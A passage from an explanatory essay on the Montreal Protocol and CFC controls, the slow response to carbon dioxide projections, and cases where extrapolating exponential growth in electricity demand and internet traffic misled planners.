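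Production then recovered with the economy and regained its 1974 level by 1987. The use of car air conditioning and foam was growing, and electronics companies were using more of another gas, CFC-113, to clean circuit boards.

Renewed growth in CFC emissions mattered more than the latest estimates of ozone loss suggested. In 1984 Michael Prather and colleagues at Harvard showed that ozone loss need not rise in proportion to chlorine. Nitrogen compounds in the stratosphere bind much of the chlorine, but once there is more chlorine than they can bind, each further addition destroys far more ozone. So even if the loss was only 2–4% at constant emissions, it could be very large if emissions grew. In early 1986 an international assessment led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) estimated that the loss would eventually reach about 9% even if releases of the two main CFCs stayed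 at their 1980 rate.

### Growth scenarios at the EPA

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs further, and in a settlement the agency accepted deadlines for deciding whether to do so. EPA staff then held workshops with industry, foreign governments and academics on how fast demand might grow. The resulting scenarios ranged from deep cuts to growth of 5% a year, with 2.5% as the central case.

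This forecast was cautious by the standards of the 1960s. At 2.5% annual growth, use would double in 28 years and grow about fivefold by 2050. In its central case, the agency projected more than 150 million additional skin cancers and over 3 million deaths among Americans alive at the time or born before 2075.

The EPA's later cost-benefit analysis projected that without controls the world would lose about half its ozone by 2100. If only the United States followed the Montreal treaty, the loss would be almost as large but would come later. If nearly every country took part, the loss would be about 1%. The treaty would cost Americans an estimated $21 billion and bring them benefits worth $3.6 trillion, while acting alone would still bring them $1.4 trillion in benefits.

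Nearly all the benefits were deaths avoided, many of them more than half a century away, so the totals depended heavily on how much weight the analysts gave to the distant future. They also assumed that people would not respond to stronger sunlight by covering up. But the estimated benefits of the treaty were 170 times its costs, and an error of a factor of ten would not have changed the conclusion. The EPA finished this analysis after the signing, but the president's Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar verdict in 1987, which helped to defeat opponents of a strong treaty within the administration. (One of them, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, had reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses.)

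### Industry and the European Community

The manufacturers' best argument was that estimates of ozone loss had been falling since 1979. Measurements also showed no clear global loss, and further research might lower the estimates again. The industry valued the goods and services that depended on CFCs at $28 billion a year in the United States alone. American firms also objected that they had already given up their spray market while European competitors had kept theirs.

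The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had agreed in 1980 to cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30% and to build no more production capacity for the two main CFCs. Because European factories were running well below capacity, output could have risen by more than half without breaching the limit. European producers, including Britain's ICI and France's Atochem, exported about a third of what they made. Britain, France and Italy were the most reluctant to go further. Many European officials suspected that DuPont secretly had substitutes ready and wanted a treaty to create a market for them.

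These positions produced a stalemate in the talks leading to the Vienna Convention of March 1985. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, and the Community proposed a worldwide cap on capacity. The Community already had such a cap, and most of the other group already had spray bans, so each side was asking the other to bear the cost. Some twenty countries signed the convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but included no controls. A separate resolution called for talks on a binding protocol by 1987.

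### What did the ozone hole contribute?

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from 300–320 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984. (The world average is about 300.) Rowland called the discovery the greatest surprise in the story. A NASA satellite had recorded similar values, but its processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

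The models had predicted a loss of a few percent, spread across the planet over several decades, but over Antarctica more than a third of the ozone was already disappearing every spring. Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, and in 1974 scientists knew almost nothing about reactions on solid particles in the stratosphere. In the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air so cold that thin clouds form in it. Chlorine compounds that are inert elsewhere react on the cloud particles, and the products destroy ozone rapidly when the sun returns.

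In 1986 and 1987 this was only one of several explanations for the hole. Some scientists thought that changing winds were bringing up air with little ozone in it, and others blamed the solar cycle. The negotiators therefore agreed to leave the hole out of their deliberations and work from the models of global loss. In April 1987 modellers met in Würzburg, in West Germany, to run the same control options through their models, and the results were close enough to persuade several doubtful delegations. Scientists flew research aircraft into the hole that August and September and found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide, the ClO of the reactions above, was highest. They announced this on 30 September, two weeks after the countries had signed the protocol on 16 September.

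Participants and historians disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the treaty rested on theory and projections. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, mostly credits the 1986 scientific assessment and a small group of determined American officials. The political scientist Karen Litfin thinks the hole created a sense of crisis that made precaution acceptable, whatever the delegates had formally agreed. According to AIP's account, the hole added "far greater urgency".

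The dates support Benedick and Parson's explanation of why there was a treaty. Governments decided to negotiate one before Farman's paper appeared, and a lawsuit, not the hole, had set the EPA's timetable. The dates are weaker evidence about why the treaty was so strong. The Community would accept little more than a freeze in December 1986 but agreed to a 50% cut nine months later, while the hole was in the news. West Germany's change of position and American pressure also help explain that shift, and nobody has found a way to separate their effects from the hole's.

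The hole did shape later decisions. In March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had fallen by 1.7–3% since 1969, and by then few scientists doubted what was causing the Antarctic losses. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the rich countries moved their deadline up to the start of 1996. Governments were by then responding to measured harm, whereas in 1987 they had acted mainly on a trend and, to a lesser extent, on the alarming hole, which nobody could yet explain.

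Government action also came too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole, which had begun to open in the late 1970s. Preventing it would have meant ending nearly all emissions by then, within a few years of the first warning. Scientists had estimated the growth of the gases very accurately, but they were wrong about the level at which the gases became dangerous, which over Antarctica was far lower than any model implied.

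### Substitutes, DuPont and a small industry

The Montreal Protocol froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it to 80% of those levels from 1993 and 50% from 1998. It also froze consumption of halons, related gases used to fight fires. Poorer countries could delay complying for ten years. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so a producer could not escape the limits by moving to one of those countries.

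A common explanation, that substitutes were available, is true of sprays, but in 1987 nobody could buy a tested replacement for the CFCs in a refrigerator or a car's air conditioner. Chemists knew of promising compounds, and DuPont said in 1986 that it could have some on the market in about five years if it could charge enough for them. The treaty made that possible, because every company now knew that its competitors would have to switch too. Replacements then came sooner and cost less than most people had expected. Some electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards with water or with a solvent made from orange peel, and others changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

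DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so its change of position was important. In September 1986 the industry's lobby group accepted limits on the global growth of CFCs, and soon afterwards DuPont called for a limit on worldwide emissions. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, who studied the company's strategy, argue that it saw a chance to move customers to more profitable products in which it led European producers. DuPont also had reason to fear strict American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors.

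The profit motive explains only part of what DuPont did. The company opposed deep cuts throughout the negotiations, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic reduction. Twenty days later, after the expert panel had reported global ozone losses, DuPont announced that it would stop making all CFCs. If it had been planning for months to profit from a phase-out, it would have had little reason to argue against one so late. The profit motive is therefore best treated only as a reason for DuPont to prefer a worldwide limit to a national one.

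Fewer than two dozen companies, nearly all of them in rich countries, made most of the world's CFCs. Officials could meet the whole industry in one room and check compliance at a few factories. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. Large chemical companies could also make the replacements, so the firms that lost CFC sales were often the ones that sold the substitutes. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from hundreds of millions of engines, boilers and power plants.

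The EPA's figures suggest another reason. If the United States stood to gain $1.4 trillion from a $21 billion policy even when no other country joined in, it didn't need to wait for others and could credibly threaten to go ahead alone. Europe had no comparable analysis at the time, and its governments probably believed the benefits were smaller. That may explain some of their reluctance just as well as the excess capacity does.

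### A treaty that its members could tighten

A 50% cut would not have saved the ozone layer, because the amount of CFCs in the atmosphere would have kept rising. The first version of the protocol succeeded mainly because its members could easily replace it with a stricter one.

Governments had agreed to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, on the basis of new scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments. For gases already on the list, a two-thirds majority could tighten the schedule, and the change would bind every member without another ratification. Governments that doubted the projections in 1987 could accept a modest first step, knowing that they would see better evidence before the next. A scheduled review is weaker than a trigger, because it commits governments only to reconsidering the controls. But engineers from companies that used CFCs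 helped write the assessments, and they could tell governments which uses had become easy to give up.

Financial aid persuaded the countries whose consumption was growing fastest to join the treaty. China and India stayed out until members set up a fund in 1990 to pay for poorer countries' switch to substitutes, and every country has since joined. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029. Members have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

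### The world avoided

Several groups have simulated what would have happened without the treaty. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues, production of ozone-depleting gases grows by 3% a year, or about tenfold between 1987 and 2065. The world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053 and then collapses within five years, because the air there becomes cold enough for the cloud chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that burns skin has more than doubled in northern summers.

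CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues estimated that uncontrolled growth in CFCs would have added about 2.5°C of warming by 2100. About 1.7°C would have come from the gases and the rest from carbon dioxide that plants damaged by ultraviolet light would have failed to absorb.

These results assume that nobody would have reacted for 80 years, which is hard to believe. A loss of 17% by 2020 would have been impossible to miss, and some treaty would surely have followed. The simulations therefore estimate the value of controlling CFCs at some point, and a shorter period is a better guide to the value of having done so in 1987. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that without the protocol the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and that a similar hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. Those harms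 are much smaller than a 67% loss, but a government that had waited for them to appear would have faced a larger stock of CFCs in the atmosphere, which would have taken decades to decline.

### Recovery and the gap in the rules

Ozone-depleting substances are leaving the atmosphere as slowly as the theory implied. Their level over Antarctica peaked around 2000, 13 years after the treaty and 26 after the first warning. It has since fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year. Its subjects include a new concern, how the ozone layer would respond to particles sprayed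 into the stratosphere to cool the planet, according to NOAA's introductory page, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was small and short-lived, while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex. It estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (roughly 10–20%) larger if chlorine levels had been as high as in 2000.

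The clearest failure so far concerns a use that the negotiators left out. Factories may still make ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstock would leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports their main results. Negotiators had also expected this use to decline, but it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 17 years, and about 3.6% of it escapes. At current rates the leaks would delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by 7 years, to about 2073. (That implies an original date of 2066, much later than the 2040 in the official assessment, probably because the study dates recovery by the amount of chlorine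 in the air and not by the ozone itself.)

Atmospheric measurements can reveal leaks of this kind before official accounts do. In 2018 scientists noticed that CFC-11 in the atmosphere was declining more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, where emissions fell again after the government cracked down on illegal production. At Kigali the members discussed adding monitoring stations in regions with few, but could not agree on how to run them.

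## Why did projections of carbon dioxide not lead to early cuts in emissions?

American scientists warned their president about carbon dioxide (CO₂) in 1965, nine years before anyone warned about CFCs. Later scientists forecast the resulting warming well, and their errors often came from expecting emissions to grow faster than they did. By about 1990 most governments accepted the trend, but emissions kept rising. Fossil fuels supplied more than 80% of the world's energy, and the alternatives usually cost more. A country that cut its emissions would also pay the whole cost but share the benefit with everyone else.

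### Which curve is exponential?

Annual emissions, the concentration of CO₂ in the air and the excess over the pre-industrial concentration have all risen steeply, but only the excess has doubled at a roughly steady rate.

Emissions grew unevenly. A panel led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle estimated emissions from fossil fuels for every decade since the 1860s in *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee. They had grown by an average of 3.2% a year, enough to double about every 22 years. But they rose by 60% from the 1890s to the 1900s and by only 6% from the 1920s to the 1930s.

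The total concentration of carbon dioxide can't have grown exponentially over the whole period, because the air already held about 280 parts per million (ppm) before industry began. But NOAA researchers David Hofmann, James Butler and Pieter Tans found that the excess above this level had doubled every 31 years since pre-industrial times (NOAA, 2009). A few months earlier, Hofmann's *The exponential increase in anthropogenic atmospheric carbon dioxide* (2009) had put the doubling time at about 35 years. More recent data fit as well. Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025) gives concentrations of 317 ppm for 1960 and 425.7 ppm for 2025, so the excess grew from 37 to 146 ppm, doubling every 33 years. The doubling time depends on the assumed pre-industrial level, and would be 28 years with 290 ppm, a common estimate in the 1970s.

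The excess grows more steadily than emissions because it is a running total. Land and ocean absorbed 49% of emissions over the past decade, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), and the rest stayed in the air. A recession or an oil crisis can cut one year's emissions noticeably but hardly changes a total that has built up over more than a century.

### Why warming rises less steeply

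CO₂ traps heat by absorbing infrared radiation, most strongly at wavelengths near 15 micrometres. The air already holds enough CO₂ to absorb nearly all the radiation there, so additional gas matters mainly at the edges of the absorption band. Absorption weakens roughly exponentially towards those edges, so each doubling of CO₂ widens the band by about the same amount. The standard formula is

ΔF = 5.35 · ln(C/C₀)

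where C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the new one and ΔF is the forcing, meaning the extra heat trapped, in watts per square metre. Any doubling adds 3.7 watts, whether it starts from 280 ppm or 500. Revelle's panel already knew that the effect was less than proportional, and estimated that a doubling would have about three times the effect of a 25% rise, not four times.

If the total carbon dioxide concentration grew by a constant percentage each year, forcing would rise in a straight line, and warming would roughly follow. But only the excess over the pre-industrial level has grown that way, so forcing has risen along a curve between a straight line and an exponential. In the table, we assume that the excess keeps doubling every 33 years.

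| Year | Excess CO₂ (ppm) | Total CO₂ (ppm) | Forcing (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 37 | 317 | 0.7 |
| 1993 | 74 | 354 | 1.3 |
| 2026 | 148 | 428 | 2.3 |
| 2059 | 296 | 576 | 3.9 |
| 2092 | 592 | 872 | 6.1 |

Between 1960 and 2026, the excess of carbon dioxide over its preindustrial level quadrupled, while the resulting forcing rose 3.4-fold. The logarithmic relationship between the two has therefore slowed the growth in forcing only a little so far, though it would matter more later in the century. Even so, measured warming has been fairly close to linear since the 1970s, at about 0.2°C per decade, partly because growth in the concentrations of some other greenhouse gases, including CFCs, slowed.

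At that rate, each year is about 0.02°C warmer than the last, while El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, can shift the global temperature by 0.1°C or more. Nobody can feel the trend from one year to the next, and a government that delays a decision by a year sees no obvious result. Temperature swings can even hide the trend for decades. Revelle's panel noted that the world had cooled slightly between 1940 and 1960, although more than 40% of the rise in CO₂ from fossil fuels occurred in those years.

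The ocean adds a further delay. In 1979 the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the science. The resulting report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, concluded that slow heating of the ocean could postpone the warming by several decades but not prevent it, so the world might see no clear sign until a large change was inevitable. According to the foreword, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

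The formula for the latest safe moment gives a rough date by which governments had to start cutting emissions. Suppose they want to keep CO₂ below 450 ppm, which would eventually cause about 2°C of warming if each doubling of CO₂ causes 3°C. That allows an excess of 170 ppm over the pre-industrial level. If it takes 40 years to replace power stations, vehicles and boilers, and the excess doubles every 33 years, governments have to start when the excess reaches 43% of the limit, or 73 ppm. It passed that level around 1990. In practice they could start somewhat later, since gradual replacement begins to slow the growth before it is complete.

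### How good were the forecasts?

A forecast of warming combines a guess about how much people will emit with a calculation of how the climate will respond, and either can be wrong without the other. A wrong guess about emissions changes when warming becomes dangerous, but a wrong calculation of the climate's response may mean that the danger is much greater than forecast or that there is none.

Revelle's panel considered three paths for fuel use after 1959: no growth, growth of 3.2% a year and growth of 5%. It expected CO₂ to rise by 14–30% by 2000, including the effect of fuel burned since 1860. The concentration in 2000 was about 30% above its mid-nineteenth-century level, at the top of that range. For the years after 1959 alone, the panel's assumptions imply a rise of 7–22%, and the actual rise was about 17%. The forecast was good on either comparison. Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and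 Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015) also calls it on target, but compares the 14–30% range with the 15.5% rise from 1965 to 2000. That figure leaves out the rise before 1965, so it makes the outcome look closer to the low end of the range than it was.

The panel could say little about how much temperatures would rise, because the calculations available to it implied that 25% more CO₂ would warm the surface by anything from 0.6°C to 4°C, depending on how water vapour behaved.

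Charney and colleagues narrowed this down, estimating that doubling CO₂ would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The climate scientist Rahmstorf (2015) calls the central figure well confirmed, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, still uses it as its best estimate.

Emissions forecasts from the 1970s were too high. Fossil fuel use had been growing by about 4% a year, and Charney and colleagues calculated that atmospheric CO₂ would double by about 2030 if this continued, or 15 to 20 years later at 2% growth. Barbat (1979), in *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2*, gave the same 2030 date, also assuming 4% growth. Emissions have grown by only about 1.5% a year since 1979. At 4% they would have reached roughly 120 billion tonnes in 2025, three times the actual figure. The early slowdown was due more to high oil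 prices, slower economic growth and nuclear power than to any effort to protect the climate, so this was an ordinary forecasting error rather than a result of people heeding the warning.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Ten matched the warming that followed, four were too warm and three were too cool. When the paper instead compared warming per unit of forcing, which removes most of the error in the emissions forecasts, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

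Several climate models from the 1970s were right partly by luck, because two errors largely cancelled out. They ignored how the ocean delays warming, which made them warm too quickly, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except CO₂, which made the forcing too small.

The best-known projection from this period came from James Hansen, a NASA scientist who testified to the US Senate in 1988. His middle scenario, B, projected about 54% more warming than actually occurred. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% too fast, mostly because Hansen expected more methane, CFCs and related gases than there turned out to be. The Montreal Protocol later restricted CFCs. Correcting for the forcing error reduces the warming error to about 20%, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison.

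*Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It's Cracked up to Be*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market advocacy group, objects that Hansen had called his highest scenario, A, "business as usual", although it overestimated warming by more than B did. That is a fair criticism of the label, and anyone who planned around A would have expected the harm too early. However, Hansen had described B as perhaps the most plausible of the three scenarios. The error in A is weak evidence against the physics because it too came mainly from forcing, which grew almost twice as fast in the scenario as in reality.

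### What Exxon knew

The oil company Exxon ran its own climate research from the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found 16 temperature projections in internal memos and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Ten of them, or 63%, matched the warming that followed. The share was 83% when each graph or table was counted once, even if it contained several scenarios. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade. Exxon's scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would be detectable by 2000, give or take five years.

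In public, however, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions or justify drastic measures. Supran and Oreskes have advised plaintiffs suing oil companies, so they are not neutral, but anyone can compare the old graphs with the temperature record.

The documents show that Exxon's managers had good forecasts, but not that governments lacked them. Exxon's projections were about as accurate as those that universities and government laboratories had published. The company's campaign could, however, make voters and politicians less sure of what those laboratories were telling them.

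### Did governments believe the projections?

Revelle's panel did not call for emissions cuts in its chapter on CO₂. It recommended more measurements and better computer models. It also suggested looking into ways to cool the planet, such as spreading reflective particles on the sea, at a cost of perhaps $500 million a year. Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* notes that the advisers proposed taxes on polluters elsewhere in the same volume, but these were for pollution in general.

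There was also a scientific case for waiting in 1979. The world would reach 2°C of warming at about 700 ppm if a doubling of CO₂ brings 1.5°C, the lower end of Charney's range, but at about 380 ppm if it brings 4.5°C. Measured as the excess over the preindustrial level, these concentrations differ by a factor of four, or about 70 years of growth. A government could reasonably want to know which estimate was more accurate before spending a great deal of money, though it would be adding to the stock of CO₂ in the meantime.

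That argument was much weaker by 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. But *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that annual emissions were 60% higher in 2018 than in 1990. People released 872 billion tonnes of CO₂ from fossil fuels between 1990 and 2019, compared with 804 billion in the previous 240 years.

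Sweden's introduction of a carbon tax in 1991 was one of the few decisions that count as acting on the trend. Signing a convention with voluntary aims does not count, because it requires little of a government. Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, is a poor explanation for the inaction of other countries. Their advisers extrapolated the growth with computers and usually overestimated future emissions.

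### Cost, distance and who should pay

The most basic obstacle was that coal, oil and gas powered nearly every car, factory and heating system. Alternatives existed for some of these uses. By 1990 France generated about three-quarters of its electricity in nuclear power stations, built to reduce its dependence on imported oil. But nuclear plants were expensive and often unpopular, solar electricity cost many times as much as electricity from coal, and there was no practical electric car.

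Much of the harm was also decades away. Economists who accept the same physics have disagreed about how much to spend on preventing it, mainly because they discount the future at different rates. At a rate of 1.4%, close to what Nicholas Stern used in his 2006 review for the British government, damage of $1,000 in a hundred years is worth about $250 today. At 5%, closer to the rate his critic William Nordhaus preferred, it is worth less than $8. Stern therefore called for deep cuts soon, and Nordhaus for modest cuts that would deepen over time. Better climate models can't settle this disagreement, because it is partly an ethical one about how much the welfare of people not yet born should count.

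CO₂ also spreads around the world, so a country that cuts its emissions gets only a small part of the benefit. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* quotes a 1965 warning from Revelle's colleagues that the changes would be "not controllable through local or even national efforts". Unlike the United States with CFCs, few governments could expect to gain from giving up fossil fuels quickly on their own.

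Deciding who should pay for cuts was very difficult. Stoddard and colleagues calculate that between 1990 and 2018 people in rich countries emitted an average of 11.3 tonnes of CO₂ each per year, compared with 3 tonnes in most developing countries and 0.3 in the poorest. Developing countries argued that those who had caused most of the problem should cut first. Rich countries replied that their cuts would achieve little if emissions elsewhere kept growing, and about half of all emissions since 1990 have come from developing countries. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound only the rich countries. The Kyoto Protocol did so, and the United States never ratified it. Inside Climate News' *World Leaders Failed to Bend the Emissions Curve for 30 Years* reports from the same study that the biggest emitters have the most power in the talks and often feel least at risk.

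### How much did organised opposition matter?

Stoddard and 22 colleagues examined nine kinds of explanation, from diplomacy and economics to lifestyles, and concluded that power, including the fossil fuel industry's influence, connected them all. They had deliberately favoured co-authors who were good at criticising mainstream views, which made this conclusion more likely. But the industry's influence was real, as oil, coal and car companies campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol through the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group, and Exxon and others spread doubt about the science.

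Opposition of this kind probably explains more about the United States than about the rest of the world. China's emissions roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2018 because it was building an industrial economy and coal was the cheapest way to power it. American advertising had little to do with that growth. Clean energy spread quickly once it became cheap, even in places with powerful fossil fuel industries, such as Texas. This suggests that cost was a larger obstacle than opposition.

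The effects of lobbying and of the high cost of alternatives to fossil fuels are hard to separate completely. Solar panels and batteries became cheap partly because governments paid for large numbers of them while they were still expensive. If lobbying delayed those subsidies, it also delayed the fall in cost.

### Have policy and cheap renewables bent the curve?

The warning arguably did work, but late. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar and wind power, and by the mid-2010s its electricity customers were paying more than €20 billion a year for this. That was a costly decision with a distant benefit, and it helped create the market for which Chinese factories learned to make cheap panels. Concern about the climate was a major reason for the policy, although Germany also wanted to replace nuclear power and build a new industry.

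Growth in emissions has since slowed. Total CO₂ emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before, according to the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Forecasts of warming by 2100 under existing policies have also fallen, from well over 3°C in 2015 to 2.8°C in the UN Environment Programme's estimate ten years later. Some of that drop came from correcting scenarios that had assumed too much coal, much as forecasters in the 1970s had assumed too much growth.

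In 2026 emissions from fossil fuels and cement will probably fall by 0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. It attributes the decline largely to the conflict in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut oil use. Emissions are falling in China, the United States and the European Union but rising by 4.4% in India. Total emissions will still reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes because of peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia.

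Corinne Le Quéré, who led a related analysis, thinks that faster growth in clean energy could start to bring emissions down within a few years. Glen Peters, of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, warns that a one-year drop does not mean emissions have peaked unless lasting changes in the energy system caused it, and he thinks the changes so far are not enough.

Even if emissions peaked for good, CO₂ would keep building up in the atmosphere. Its concentration will average 427.7 ppm in 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level. If it keeps rising by about 2.6 ppm a year, its average over the past decade, the excess over the pre-industrial level will take nearly 60 years to double again instead of 33. CO₂ would then reach twice its pre-industrial level in the late 2070s rather than in 2030, as the 4% forecast implied. To hold the concentration steady, the world would have to cut emissions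 by about half immediately and then keep cutting, because land and ocean would gradually absorb less. The Global Carbon Budget estimates that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes of CO₂ before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

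## When does extrapolating an exponential trend go wrong?

Climate scientists in the 1970s overestimated future emissions because they assumed that fuel use would keep growing as fast as before. Similar assumptions led American utilities to build power stations for demand that never came, and telecom firms to lay cables for internet traffic that was growing far more slowly than they believed. Both lost a great deal of money. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases, in an epidemic that ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. But forecasters who expected growth to level off have often been just as wrong, as the International Energy Agency was about solar power. Nobody can tell from the curve alone whether growth will continue or level off.

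### Two ceilings, one early curve

On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has used up. If K is the ceiling, x₀ the starting size and T the initial doubling time, the size after a time t is

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T))

While x is far below K, this nearly equals the exponential x₀ · 2^(t/T). The table shows two quantities that start at 1 and at first double once per period, but have ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000.

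| Periods elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 6,210 |

After five periods, the two quantities differ by less than 3%, even though one ceiling is ten times the other, and most real measurements are noisier than that. If harm begins at 2,000, only the quantity with the higher ceiling will reach that level, in about six more periods.

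Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that assuming a logistic curve does not solve the problem, because real growth may slow down differently. They describe curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then start to slow. Even perfect data from before that point would not reveal the ceiling. In one of their simulations, two epidemics in populations with different immunity follow the same path for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

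People who fit a logistic curve tend to get a ceiling that is too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, notes that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as they can, and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues say that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. They cite a July 2020 study that predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Similarly, METR did not fit a logistic curve to AI task horizons because small differences in the data would lead to wildly different ceilings.

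Both the claim that an exponential trend will continue and the claim that it will soon level off therefore need evidence beyond the trend data about what drives the growth and what could stop it.

### Electricity after 1973

American electricity sales grew by about 7% a year from 1960 to 1973, enough to double every ten years. A large power station took up to ten years to plan and build, so a utility that expected this growth to continue had to start building for twice its current demand.

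Then oil prices rose steeply and the economy slowed. At 7% a year, sales would have nearly doubled between 1973 and 1983, but they rose by only about 26%. In 1974 the utilities' national reliability council still expected peak demand to grow by more than 7% a year for the next decade. It lowered its forecast almost every year after that, but growth kept falling short of the new forecasts.

By the early 1980s, American utilities had over 30% more capacity than they needed at peak demand, although a margin of 15–20% was usually considered enough. They cancelled about 100 planned nuclear reactors, some of them half built. In Washington State, a group of public utilities had started five reactors and finished only one. In 1983 the group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history.

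Demand had grown so steadily partly because electricity kept getting cheaper. For decades, each new generation of power stations was larger and burned less fuel per unit of electricity, but those gains had mostly run out by the late 1960s. A planner who had asked which causes of the growth were nearly used up, as Gordon Moore did for computer chips in 1975, would have had a reason to doubt the forecast before the oil crisis. Utilities then raised their prices to pay for the power stations they had built to meet the forecast, and customers used less. This made the forecast partly self-defeating, since acting on it helped make it wrong, although fuel prices and the weak economy probably mattered more.

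### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

Unlike the utilities, which had measured past growth correctly, telecom firms in the late 1990s got even that wrong. *Growth in the "New Economy"* traces one well-known version of their claim about traffic growth to an April 1998 report by the US Department of Commerce. The report cited an estimate by the network company UUNET that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew about 12.5-fold a year.

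Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, showed in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main American networks was only about doubling each year, rather than every three months as people had claimed. He found that traffic had grown at the faster rate for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but simple arithmetic ruled it out as a lasting trend. The main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had doubled every three months from then until the end of 2000, it would have grown nearly 17-million-fold, and each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were typically online for less than an hour a day.

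Odlyzko tested some people's belief that traffic would grow much faster if networks had room for it, using the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States. Traffic on the link grew by a steady 88% a year from 1996 to 2001. When the operator tripled the congested link's capacity in late 1998, traffic spurted only briefly.

The industry built for the faster growth. According to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, the length of American long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, and new equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

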